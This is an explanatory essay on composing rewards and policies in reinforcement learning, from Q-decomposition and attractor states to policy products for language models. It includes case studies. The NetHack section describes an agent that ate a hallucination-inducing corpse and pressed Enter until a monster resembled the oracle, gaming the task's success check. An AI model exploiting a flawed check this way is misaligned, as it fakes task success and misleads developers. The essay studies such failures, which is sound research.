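Splitting an agent into parts can make learning much easier. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a rabbit on a five-by-five grid that must find food and avoid a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be in 25 places, so a single learner faces 25³ = 15,625 situations. If one part tracks only the rabbit and the food, and another tracks only the rabbit and the wolf, each faces 25² = 625.

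The rabbit still makes one move at a time, so something has to choose it. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) uses a central arbitrator. Each part has its own reward and learns a *Q-value* for every action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow. The arbitrator adds the parts' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the Q-values for going north, east and south are 3, 2 and 0 for food, and −4, 0 and 1 for the wolf. The totals are −1, 2 and 1, so the rabbit goes east, although neither part ranks east first. If the arbitrator received only each part's top-ranked action, it would have to choose between north and south.

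The reward that follows an action depends on what the agent does next, so every Q-value rests on an assumption about later actions. If all the parts assume the policy $\pi$ that the combined agent really follows, the arbitrator's total is correct, for the same reason that average scores add up:

$$Q^{\pi}_{1+2}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}_1(s,a) + Q^{\pi}_2(s,a)$$

Two standard learning rules, Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in which next action they use to update the Q-value. After an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, Sarsa moves the Q-value towards $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning moves it towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, which assumes that the agent will take whichever next action is best for this reward. That assumption holds for an agent with one reward once learning is complete, but it fails for one part of a combined agent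 whenever the arbitrator picks a different action. Russell and Zimdars found that parts using Sarsa lead to a globally optimal policy, while parts using Q-learning lead to a suboptimal one.

Sarsa gives the right totals because the parts learn while the arbitrator chooses the actions. If an agent learned alone, its Q-values estimate the return it would get by staying in sole control, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse finished agents.

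### An agent that waits for ever

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) showed that such an assumption can stop an agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose an agent can take prize 1, take prize 2 or wait. Prize 1 is worth 1 to the first part and nothing to the second, prize 2 is the reverse, and taking either prize ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Taking a prize has a total Q-value of 1. Waiting has a Q-value of 0.9 for each part, because the first part's is calculated as if the agent will take prize 1 on the next step, and the second part's as if it will take prize 2. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, so the agent waits at every step and never collects either prize.

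The correct value of waiting one step is 0.9, since the agent can get only one of the prizes. The mistake comes from picking the best future for each part separately and then adding the results. The resulting total is never lower than the total from picking one future for both parts, and it is higher whenever their best futures differ.

Laroche and colleagues compare the case with Buridan's ass, the hungry and thirsty donkey that dies because it cannot decide between eating and drinking. Tossing a coin would save the donkey because its options are tied, but it wouldn't help the agent, which scores waiting at 1.8 and going for either prize at 1. The agent can also get stuck when the prizes are unequal. If they are worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, it waits whenever $\gamma$ exceeds both $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$ and $r_2/(r_1+r_2)$. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting scores highest unless one prize is worth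 at least nine times as much as the other.

A state $x$ is an *attractor* if

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(x,a)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of part $j$. The left side is the highest total that any available action achieves. The right side is the total for staying put for one step if every part could then have its favourite action. Laroche and colleagues proved that a state is an attractor exactly when the combined agent would stay there if it could. If no action keeps it in place, it may instead wander for ever among a set of such states.

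The goals need not exclude each other. In another of their examples, the agent stands against a wall with three fruits, each two steps away in a different direction. It could eat all three, one after another. But a step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, so the total value of that step is $\gamma+2\gamma^3$, or 2.36 at a discount factor of 0.9. Walking into the wall wastes a step but leaves every fruit two steps away, for a total of $3\gamma^2$, or 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

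Neither reward favours waiting or walking into walls. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its behaviour might conclude that it aims to stay within reach of everything, but none of its parts has that goal and the summed reward doesn't favour it.

### Remedies and their costs

Laroche and colleagues call a part *progressive* if, by its own Q-values, no action is worse than losing a turn. If every part is progressive, attractors cannot occur. Scheduling can meet this condition when each part handles one job and working on another job merely delays it. Navigation usually doesn't, because a step towards one target is often a step away from another. An agent without attractors keeps making progress, but it may still choose a poor route.

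Lowering the discount factor can also rule out attractors. A discount factor of at most $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of actions, is low enough if the agent can undo every move, outcomes are certain and no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, the limit is one third. But a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.4, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.0001 of its value, compared with 0.35 at 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the parts with a low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruit.

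Laroche and colleagues also considered changing how the parts account for later actions. In *agnostic* planning, each part computes its Q-values as if all later actions will be random. Every part then plans for the same future, so attractors disappear, but the agent becomes too cautious. It would avoid crossing a bridge, for example, because moving at random there would probably make it fall off. In *empathic* planning, each part computes its Q-values using the actions that the arbitrator will actually choose. If every part can observe the full state, this converges to the optimal policy. Parts that observe only their own fruit or ghost can't predict the arbitrator's choices exactly, so convergence is no longer guaranteed, though Laroche and colleagues never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments.

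The methods were compared in Pac-Boy, a maze game in which the agent gains 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching either of two randomly moving ghosts. When the parts used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went straight to the centre and stayed there until a ghost approached. It scored barely better than a simple learner without parts. The same parts with a discount factor of 0.4 came close to the best possible score, as did empathic planning at 0.9. The agnostic agent rarely collected all the fruit.

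All these changes require retraining the parts. Generalized policy improvement, described in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018), keeps the finished policies and re-evaluates them. During training, the developer records how much of *every* reward each policy goes on to collect, including the rewards it was not trying to increase. Adding these figures gives the policy's true value on the summed reward. The combined agent then picks the action with the highest value, assuming it follows one of the finished policies from the next step onwards. In the two-prize case, waiting is worth only 0.9 under either policy, so the agent takes a prize. The combined agent is guaranteed to do at least as well on the summed reward as the best of the finished policies.

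Generalized policy improvement can still miss a compromise that takes several steps. Suppose the agent can take a prize worth 10 on reward 1, take a prize worth 10 on reward 2, or enter a corridor that leads to a prize worth 9 on both. Any prize ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.95. Entering the corridor and taking the shared prize is worth 0.95 × 18 = 17.1 in total. But once inside, either finished policy would turn back for its prize of 10, which is worth 9.5 after discounting, rather than take the shared prize for 9. Generalized policy improvement therefore values the corridor at 0.95 × 9.5, about 9, and takes a prize worth 10. Adding the original Q-values is even worse. At the entrance, the corridor totals 18.05 against 10 for either prize, so the agent goes in. Inside, turning back totals 19 against 18 for the shared prize, so the agent goes back to the entrance and repeats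 the loop forever.

### Arbitrators and incomparable scales

The scale of each reward affects summed Q-values just as it affects a weighted sum. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied all the wolf part's rewards by 10, the rabbit's score settled at a lower level, even though the parts learned with Sarsa.

Could a better arbitrator avoid the problem? Bhat, Isbell and Mateas argued in 2006 that no ideal arbitrator exists. As Simpkins and Isbell set out the argument, an arbitrator should meet five conditions:

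- It works for any set of parts.
- If every part prefers the same action, it picks that action.
- Its choice between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
- Multiplying one part's Q-values by a constant doesn't change its choice.
- No single part always decides.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator can meet all five. This result comes from Kenneth Arrow's 1950 impossibility theorem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences.

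If Q-values can't be compared across parts, the arbitrator has little to use except each part's ranking of the moves. Suppose three parts rank the moves, from best to worst, as north–east–south, east–south–north and south–north–east. Two of the three rank north above east, two rank east above south, and two rank south above north. So whichever move the arbitrator picks, two of the three parts prefer the same other move.

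If all the Q-values are positive and zero means the same thing for every part, the arbitrator can avoid this problem by multiplying the Q-values instead of adding them. Doubling one part's values then doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged. But the first condition requires an arbitrator that works for any parts, including those with negative values, and the zero point of a reward is often as arbitrary as its unit.

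In practice, designers give up one of the conditions. Simpkins and Isbell gave up the last one. Their arbitrator, Arbi-Q, has its own reward and learns which part to put in charge in each state, so the size of the parts' Q-values no longer matters. Its performance did not drop when they multiplied the wolf part's rewards by 10. However, somebody has to write the arbitrator's reward, and that reward must already set how much danger a given amount of food is worth. Arbi-Q also carries out only one part's preferred action, so in the earlier example it could send the rabbit north or south but not east.

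*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes the same problem in agents that combine several ethical theories. It proposes that a theory's influence should depend on its credibility, regardless of the scale it uses, which leads to voting. Arrow's theorem then implies that a deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives must let one theory decide everything.

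Training even a single reward model on several people's choices means combining preferences that may conflict. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not satisfy the condition that the ranking of two options should not depend on a third. Suppose ten people compare each pair of three replies. Six prefer A to B, nine prefer B to C, and nine prefer C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted scores follow the total number of wins, which are 13 for B, 10 for C and 7 for A. The model therefore ranks B above A although most people chose A over B, and removing C from the data would reverse that order.

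The impossibility result is less of a problem for a developer combining two particular parts than for one who wants a method that can arbitrate between any parts. The developer can still choose sensible weights for food and safety, but can't derive them from the parts alone.

### Multiplying the policies

For language models, it is more common to combine probabilities than Q-values. The KL penalty makes the mathematics simple. If $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, ideal training on a reward $r$ produces the policy

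$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z_r(x)}$$

for a prompt $x$ and reply $y$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the training objective, the average reward minus the penalty. For any policy $\pi$, the objective equals

$$\lambda\ln Z_r(x)-\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique best policy.

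Rewards appear in the exponent, and adding exponents means multiplying. The ideal policy for $r_1+r_2$ is therefore

$$\pi_{1+2}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_1(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". If the rewards have weights, each fraction is raised to the power of its weight. The logarithm of each fraction is that policy's *log-ratio*, which measures how much more or less likely training has made a reply. Combining the policies amounts to adding weighted log-ratios to the reference model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, use this rule to predict what training on a combined reward would produce, and test the predictions against models that they trained directly.

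Suppose a reference model gives three replies equal probability and the penalty coefficient is 1. Reply A scores well only on reward 1, reply B scores well only on reward 2, and reply C scores nearly as well as A on reward 1 and nearly as well as B on reward 2.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Policy trained on reward 1 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
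| Policy trained on reward 2 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Average of the two policies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Product of the two policies | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Policy trained on the sum | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

The product of the two policies exactly matches the policy for the summed reward. Averaging them is equivalent to picking one of the two at random for each reply, so A and B stay common because each is highly likely under one policy. In the product, a low probability under either policy lowers a reply's combined probability, and C becomes the most likely reply.

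The effect grows as the penalty shrinks. With a coefficient of 0.1, each policy gives C about 0.7 per cent of the time, but the product gives it about 99.99 per cent of the time. Policy 1 gives B a probability of about two in a billion, and policy 2 gives A the same probability, so C is the only reply that neither policy has almost eliminated. If C is the harmful shortcut from the discussion of weighted sums, this is misalignment by composition. A developer who sampled a few dozen replies from each policy could easily miss it, but the exact probabilities would reveal it, because in this ideal case they determine how the combination behaves.

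### What the product rule assumes

The match in the table depends on several conditions, including that both policies started from the same reference model. Suppose instead that policy 2 started from a model that gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If the developer multiplies the policies as though they shared the uniform reference, C falls from 0.58 to 0.40, because the second model's low starting probability for C is mistaken for a low reward. A developer who has both reference models can correct this by dividing each policy's probabilities by those of its own reference model.

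The penalties must also match. If policy 2 were trained with half the penalty for moving away from the reference model, its log-ratios would be twice as large. The product would then optimise $r_1+2r_2$ and give the three replies probabilities of about 0.05, 0.36 and 0.59. This is the problem of units again. A developer who knows both penalty coefficients can fix it by raising policy 2 to the power of one half, but published weights don't always come with the coefficients. Hamidieh and colleagues also note that some of their training methods discarded the scale of the reward. A policy's distance from the reference model is then a poor guide to how large its reward was, so they sometimes had to strengthen the product before comparing it with a directly trained model.

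Full convergence is harder to guarantee, since real training can stop short of the optimum and the network may not be able to represent it. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore treat each log-ratio as an implicit reward, the reward for which the trained policy would be optimal. If policy 1 never learned that C was better than B, its implicit rewards might be 2, 0 and 0, and the product would give C a probability of only 0.23. The product combines what the policies learned, which may differ from the rewards they were trained on. A policy trained directly on the sum would also have errors, but not necessarily the same ones. It might discover C because its summed reward is so high, or it might never try C.

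The last condition is that the developer multiplies the probabilities of whole replies. Nobody can list every possible reply to make the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Because language models write one token at a time, developers instead multiply the probabilities of the next token, rescale them, pick a token and repeat. Hamidieh and colleagues treat this as an approximation, since it generally gives different results from multiplying the probabilities of whole replies.

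For example, suppose two policies write two-word recipes, and the developer combines them with weights of one half. Both begin with "Bake" or "Boil" equally often. After "Bake", the first policy continues with "cake" 99 per cent of the time and "bread" 1 per cent, while the second does the reverse. After "Boil", both continue with "pasta" 99 per cent of the time and "eggs" 1 per cent. Multiplying their probabilities word by word gives "Bake" a probability of 50 per cent, because the policies agree about the first word. Multiplying the probabilities of whole recipes gives it only about 17 per cent, because each recipe that starts with "Bake" is very unlikely under one of the policies. The word-by-word method accounts for this disagreement only after it has chosen "Bake", when the only options left are "cake" and "bread".

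### How disagreement turns into error

The recipe writer and the agent that waits for two prizes both fail because the combination doesn't take future disagreement into account. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) worked out how large this error can be in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They studied agents that receive a bonus for varying their actions, which has the same effect as a KL penalty towards a reference model that acts at random. For such agents, averaging two finished sets of Q-values amounts to multiplying the two policies at each step.

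The averaged Q-values are never lower than the correct ones for the averaged reward. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that the excess is at most $C^*$. This is the total disagreement between the policies over all future states, with later states discounted, when the agent acts to make that total as large as possible. They measured disagreement by the Rényi divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and infinite if they don't overlap. A further theorem limits how much reward the combined policy can lose. The loss is small if the two policies agree in the states the combined policy visits, or if one is indifferent where the other has a preference.

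They tested this in a simulation where an arm pushes a cylinder across a table. One policy learned to push it to a line on the left, no matter how far down it ended up, and another to a line at the bottom, no matter how far across. Their combination pushed it to the corner where the lines meet, with an average error of 0.11, the same as for a policy trained directly on that corner.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for policies that always take the same action in a given state, since two such policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical. The error can still be small, though. A method that learns such policies also combined reasonably well on the cylinder task, and Haarnoja and colleagues describe their bound as "likely quite loose". On a real robot, they combined a policy for stacking Lego blocks with one for avoiding an obstacle. The stacking policy alone hit the obstacle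 every time and completed the stack in 3 of 10 attempts, while the combination avoided the obstacle and completed the stack in all 10. However, the avoidance policy had also learned to move towards the target block, so the two policies already partly agreed.

Hunt and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact correction. For a task that gives reward 1 a weight of $b$ and reward 2 a weight of $1-b$, the correct Q-value is

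$$Q^*_b(s,a)=b\,Q_1(s,a)+(1-b)\,Q_2(s,a)-C_b(s,a)$$

where $C_b$ measures how much the policies will disagree after this action. In the recipe example, with weights of one half, the correction for "Boil" is zero because the policies agree on everything that follows. For "Bake" it is the negative logarithm of $2\sqrt{0.99\times0.01}$, or about 1.61. Subtracting it multiplies the odds of "Bake" by about 0.2, which turns 50 per cent into the correct 17 per cent.

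Anyone can calculate the correction by hand for two words, but in a long task the agent has to learn it for every state, action and weighting. Hunt and colleagues showed that learning it requires no information beyond what was needed to train the two policies, and their corrected agents matched or outperformed the existing methods in all their tests. But the correction is much harder to estimate for more than two policies, so the developer loses some of the advantage of combining finished policies.

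## Experiments with game-playing agents given a second reward

The theorems about sums and products mostly describe agents that have finished learning. In a hard game, an agent trained on one reward may never reach a situation where it receives that reward. Adding a second reward can then change the result by changing what the agent can find. This happened in NetHack, and the term "misalignment by composition" comes from that case. In NetHack, the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and goes down level by level. The dungeon is new in every game, so an agent can't memorise a route.

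### A reward made from a language model's opinions

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to give a NetHack agent some of the common sense people have, such as guessing that a key may open a door. An untrained agent has to discover this by trial and error.

NetHack shows a short message, such as "The door opens", on 10 to 20 per cent of screens. Klissarov and colleagues collected about ten million screens from agents in training and sampled 500,000 pairs. They gave the messages from each pair to the language model Llama 2 70B and asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, compare the two messages, and choose the better one or neither. The prompt also listed killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs as ways to raise the game score. They then used the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model to predict these choices from the messages alone. Messages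 about opening doors, finding hidden passages, going downstairs and killing monsters scored highest, and kicking a kitten scored near the bottom.

Klissarov and colleagues then set the reward to zero for the lower-scoring half of messages and divided each remaining reward by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the current game. A second "The door opens" therefore earns an eighth as much as the first. However often the agent opens doors, its total reward from this message can't exceed about 1.2 times the first reward. When they removed the division, the agent got stuck in loops, trying to get armour and weapons that this version of the game didn't let it use.

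The loops show a risk of rewarding useful steps as well as results. Opening a door is valuable mainly because of what may lie behind it, and Klissarov and colleagues note that their reward resembles a value function. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, using an example with an intermediate goal, that adding even a little of a value function to a reward can make a severely misaligned policy the best one. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by subtracting reward when the agent leaves a valuable state, which the message reward does not do.

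The last step was to add the message reward to the reward for a task:

$$r_{\text{total}}=\alpha_1 r_{\text{message}}+\alpha_2 r_{\text{task}}$$

### Combining the rewards to raise the game score

The combination worked well when the task was to score points. An agent trained only on the game score rushed down the dungeon and met monsters it was too weak to fight. An agent trained only on the message reward killed more monsters, gained more experience, lived longer and achieved a higher game score than the first agent.

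The agent trained on both rewards scored highest. It learned to fight, then used that skill to go deeper and collect more gold, but it died sooner than the message-only agent. Someone who had watched the other two agents might have predicted most of this.

The agent performed best when both rewards had a weight of about 0.1. As Klissarov and colleagues gave the game score more weight, the agent scored fewer points, until it did no better than the agent trained on the score alone. This could not happen with an ideal optimiser, because raising a reward's weight can never reduce how much of that reward an ideal optimiser collects on average. A real agent also has to learn the necessary skills, and here it was learning them from the message reward.

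The message reward improved behaviour in other ways too. Each player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points. The score-only agent killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time, while the message-only agent did so about a third of the time, though that rate varied widely.

### Hallucinating the oracle

A harder task was to find the oracle, a character several levels down. The environment gives a reward of 50 when the agent stands next to her and nothing before that. Klissarov and colleagues weighted this reward by 10 and the message reward by 0.1, so ignoring the discount for delay, finding the oracle was worth as much as 5,000 new messages that each scored one standard deviation above average. But this reward gave no guidance to an agent that had never found her.

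D'Oro reports in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that an agent trained only on the task reward never found the oracle, and neither did one trained only on the message reward. The agent trained on both succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. No earlier method had made meaningful progress without learning from human games.

When the researchers watched the successful agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. Instead, it did the following:

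1. It stayed alive for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, one of the game's hundreds of kinds of monster.
2. It killed the mold and immediately ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as randomly chosen characters from elsewhere in the game.
3. It found another monster and stood next to it without attacking, although it would normally have fought.
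4. The monster's appearance kept changing until it looked like the oracle. The environment checked only whether the oracle's symbol was next to the agent's, so it declared the task complete.

A reader of D'Oro's post questioned whether this was plausible. With about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would need to spend around 137 turns beside one to have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the oracle, and a weak character would rarely survive that long. One of the study's lead authors looked again and found that the agent was also pressing "Enter", which changed the hallucination without letting any game time pass, so the monster couldn't attack. The agent could keep pressing the key until the oracle appeared.

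The agent found the strategy by trial and error. The language model did not suggest any of it, because it had finished comparing messages before the agent started training.

### Why the combination found the flaw

The task reward was flawed because it didn't depend on whether the oracle was real. An agent trained on that reward alone was too weak to exploit the flaw. Training with the message reward taught it to survive and fight, so it could get to the yellow mold. The message reward may also have helped more directly, since its highest-scoring messages included several reports of a kill and two prompts about whether to eat a corpse, but the study didn't test whether these mattered.

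The NetHack case counts as misalignment by composition only in a limited sense. In the earlier (9, 9) example, an agent trained ideally on either reward alone would have avoided the shortcut. In NetHack, hallucinating the oracle always earned the full task reward, so a capable enough agent might have learned to do it from that reward alone. D'Oro counts the agent trained only on the task reward as aligned, but acknowledges that it was simply incompetent. Training on each reward separately therefore gave false reassurance. Someone who read the code for the success check and knew about hallucinations could have spotted the flaw.

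*AI Finds A Way* (2026) accordingly describes the result as a familiar kind of reward hacking by a more competent agent. General skill made the hack possible, but it didn't determine which solution the agent learned. Klissarov and colleagues also tried a reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning, which called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", asked the language model to comment on its uncertainty, and asked which message showed more improvement towards the goal. Agents trained with the two prompts did about equally well on the score task. On the oracle task, however, the agent with the original prompt hallucinated, while the agent with the reworded prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

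The researchers also closed the loophole by counting a success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent trained on both rewards still solved the task, though less often. So it could also use the skills it had gained for the intended goal, and the hack was probably just easier to learn.

Neither reward alone led to any success on the oracle task, so a developer going by those results would have predicted a success rate close to zero for the combined agent. On seeing the actual rate of 30 per cent, the developer would then have mistaken it for real progress. A developer testing the method with a small model could have missed the problem, because the agents completed the task much less consistently when Klissarov and colleagues replaced Llama 2 70B with versions of 7 or 13 billion parameters.

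D'Oro suggests that engineers may hardly be able to predict whether a system like this will turn out aligned. The evidence for such a broad claim is thin. The study describes this kind of failure in one of five tasks and compares only two wordings of the prompt on it, which is little basis for judging how often such failures occur. Other changes to the prompt had roughly the effects one would expect. Asking the language model to prefer gold led to 106 per cent more gold, and asking it to prefer combat led to 150 per cent more kills. However, the combat prompt also made the reward encourage attacks on the pet.

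Later NetHack research treats the hack as a known problem. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) includes the oracle task "for completeness" and notes that agents can solve it by reward hacking, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether an agent found the real oracle. Klissarov et al. (2025), in *MaestroMotif*, use a language model to design a separate reward for each skill and then to write code that combines the trained skills. Separate rewards make it easier to trace a behaviour to the reward that produced it, but the combining code can have its own flaws.

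### Boxes and balls

Combining two policies can also work as intended. Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2021), in *Policy Fusion for Adaptive and Customizable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to help game designers change a character's behaviour without retraining the character. In one of their games, a main policy took about 66 hours to train, while a smaller policy for one new behaviour took about 6.

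Their simplest test took place in a simulated room containing up to five objects, each a red box or a green ball. One policy earned 1 point for each box it collected, and the other earned 1 point for each ball. Both saw the room through a camera and could turn left or right, move forward or back, or pick something up. Sestini and colleagues compared four ways of combining them. Besides averaging the policies' probabilities (the *mixture*) and multiplying them (the *product*), they tried two new methods:

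- The *entropy threshold* hands control to the added policy whenever it is surer of its choice than the main policy, give or take a fixed margin.
- The *entropy-weighted mixture* averages the policies, but gives the added policy more weight the surer it is.

Both new methods measure sureness by *entropy*, which is low when a policy strongly favours one action and high when it spreads its probability evenly. If it is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the entropy-weighted mixture is

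$$\pi_{\text{combined}} = H\,\pi_{\text{main}} + (1-H)\,\pi_{\text{added}}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the added policy.

For example, suppose the box policy is the main one and gives its favourite action a probability of 96 per cent, with 1 per cent for each of the other four. If there is no ball in sight, the ball policy gives every action 20 per cent. If there is a ball on the right and a box on the left, the ball policy is as sure about turning right as the box policy is about turning left. The methods then behave as follows:

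| Method | Box ahead, no ball: move forward | Box left, ball right: turn left | Box left, ball right: turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 58% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Product | 96% | 49% | 49% |
| Entropy threshold | 96% | 1% | 96% |
| Entropy-weighted mixture | 96% | 14% | 83% |

When no ball is in sight, an indifferent policy adds random moves under the plain mixture but not under the other methods. When the policies disagree, an agent using the mixture or the product turns left and right equally often, so it may waste time switching back and forth. With either of the two entropy methods, the agent usually settles on one object.

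All four methods improved the combined score. The entropy-weighted mixture did best, and the product came second. Sestini and colleagues also trained one agent from scratch on the sum of the two rewards and fine-tuned another, which already collected boxes, on the same sum. The entropy-weighted mixture matched both agents without any training on the sum.

The task was well suited to combining rewards. Each object was worth 1 point, so the rewards had the same scale, and collecting a box only delayed collecting the balls. The rewards also counted exactly what the designers wanted, whereas seeing the oracle's symbol was not the same as finding the oracle. However, the comparison used average scores over 1,000 games, which can hide rare odd behaviour.

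Sestini and colleagues then tested DeepCrawl, a dungeon game with 19 possible actions, and trained the added policies mostly from human demonstrations. The results were more mixed. Adding a policy for collecting useful items made the agent win more often against its original version, and with two such policies it won more than 70 per cent of games. But every method lowered the agent's score on its original reward. When the added policy was trained to avoid items that the main policy had learned to collect, the plain mixture failed completely. With the product, the agent avoided the items, but much of its other behaviour changed.

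In one DeepCrawl test, the entropy-weighted mixture beat training on the summed reward. Sestini and colleagues suggest this was because the hand-written and learned rewards had different scales. Combining policies avoided the problem, since probabilities add up to 1. In another test, designers added a new object to the game. An agent retrained from scratch ignored it, whereas the combined agent used it well. However, the retrained agent had only the original reward, while the combined agent included a policy trained specifically to use the object.

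### Steering a finished agent

A designer may also want to add a second signal to an agent that has already learned to maximise a fixed reward. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures. In each scene, the player chooses from a list of actions, which annotators have labelled for harms such as deception, killing and stealing, and for gains in power.

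The researchers trained a separate agent to score points in each of ten games, and then left the agents' networks unchanged. They also trained a classifier for each kind of harm or power, using different games, to judge whether an action has that attribute. During play, they mixed the agent's preferences with a classifier's:

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{game}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{attribute}}(a)$$

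Here $P_{\text{game}}$ comes from the agent's Q-values and $P_{\text{attribute}}$ from the classifier, which gives higher probabilities to actions that seem less likely to have the unwanted attribute. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the classifier's weight in choosing actions, from 0 (only the agent's Q-values count) to 1 (only the classifier counts).

In one scene that Mujtaba and colleagues show, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. If the agent alone would kill him with a probability of 90 per cent and the classifier gives killing only 5 per cent, the steered agent with $\alpha=0.5$ kills him 47.5 per cent of the time. Even if the classifier gave killing zero probability, the steered agent would still kill him 45 per cent of the time, because neither probability can rule out an action by itself when the two are averaged.

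Steering can also be reversed to favour actions that have the attribute, and the table shows both directions. Points are a percentage of those available, and harms are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100. The figures for points and all violations are averages over agents steered on one attribute each, while those for deception come from agents steered on deception.

| Classifier's share (α) | Points, steering away | All violations, steering away | Points, steering towards | All violations, steering towards | Deception, steering away | Deception, steering towards |
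|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 29.7 | 162.1 | 29.7 | 162.1 | 141.8 | 141.8 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 19.3 | 107.8 | 92.5 | 111.5 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 17.1 | 109.3 | 84.5 | 128.5 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 15.6 | 109.8 | 78.3 | 137.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 14.4 | 109.8 | 70.6 | 158.8 |

With light steering ($\alpha=0.2$), total violations fall from 162 to 106 when the classifiers discourage violations, and to 108 when they *encourage* them. Most of the drop therefore can't come from the classifiers' ethical judgements. It is probably because mixing disrupts the agent's play in either direction, and an agent that plays worse has fewer chances to profit from harmful actions, which these games often reward. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the weak effect of encouraging violations to the agent's already high violation count and to classifier errors. Those factors could explain why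 violations didn't rise, but less easily why they fell by a third.

The difference between the two directions is a better measure of what the classifiers contribute. For deception, it grows from 19 at $\alpha=0.2$ to 88 at $\alpha=0.8$, so a designer can predict that giving the classifiers more control will have a larger effect on the chosen attribute. But between those settings, steering away from deception lowers it by only 22, while steered agents lose on average about a third of their remaining points. At $\alpha=1$, the classifiers alone choose the actions, and the agents score no more points than random play.

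### Training against harm or steering away from it

The MACHIAVELLI paper had earlier proposed an "artificial conscience", which penalises harmful actions during training. Agents trained this way scored 27.7 points, with total violations at 105.7. Steering with $\alpha=0.2$ brought violations to about the same level but reduced the score to 19.2, so the training penalty lost far fewer points for a similar level of violations. Steering can, however, target one kind of harm. With $\alpha=0.5$, it lowered deception to 78.9, compared with 98.4 for the artificial conscience. It also needs no retraining when the designer wants different behaviour.

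Applying light steering to agents that already had the artificial conscience lowered their scores by about 9 points and reduced total violations by less than 2. This supports the explanation that the mixing itself damages play.

Averages over ten games are a rough guide. The unsteered agent's score for killing averaged 162, with a standard deviation of 190 across the games, so a few games could account for much of the average. The reductions in stealing, spying, trespassing and the pursuit of money were not statistically significant.

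*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports a better trade-off with a different method on another MACHIAVELLI game. Violations fell from 30.0 to 8.2 per cent, while the agent kept 76 per cent of its reward. However, the method's default action in each scene was the one with the fewest violations according to the benchmark's labels. An agent outside the benchmark would not have those labels.

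### When one kind of harm replaces another

Steering lowers an agent's score partly because of false alarms. The classifier for killing caught 94 per cent of the actions that involved killing, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged involved killing. The classifier for unfairness was less precise, with roughly one correct flag in 75. An agent steered by these classifiers avoids many harmless actions that would have earned points. Mujtaba and colleagues preferred false alarms to missed harms, which is reasonable in a game but could make an assistant very unhelpful.

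Reducing one harm also affected others. Killing, physical harm, stealing and the pursuit of power tended to rise and fall together, so steering the agent away from one often reduced the rest. Deception and spying tended to rise when killing and physical harm fell. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects the choices in the games, where the alternative to killing someone is often to lie to them. A designer would have needed to know which other actions the games offered, as well as that the classifier discouraged killing, to predict that the agent would lie more.

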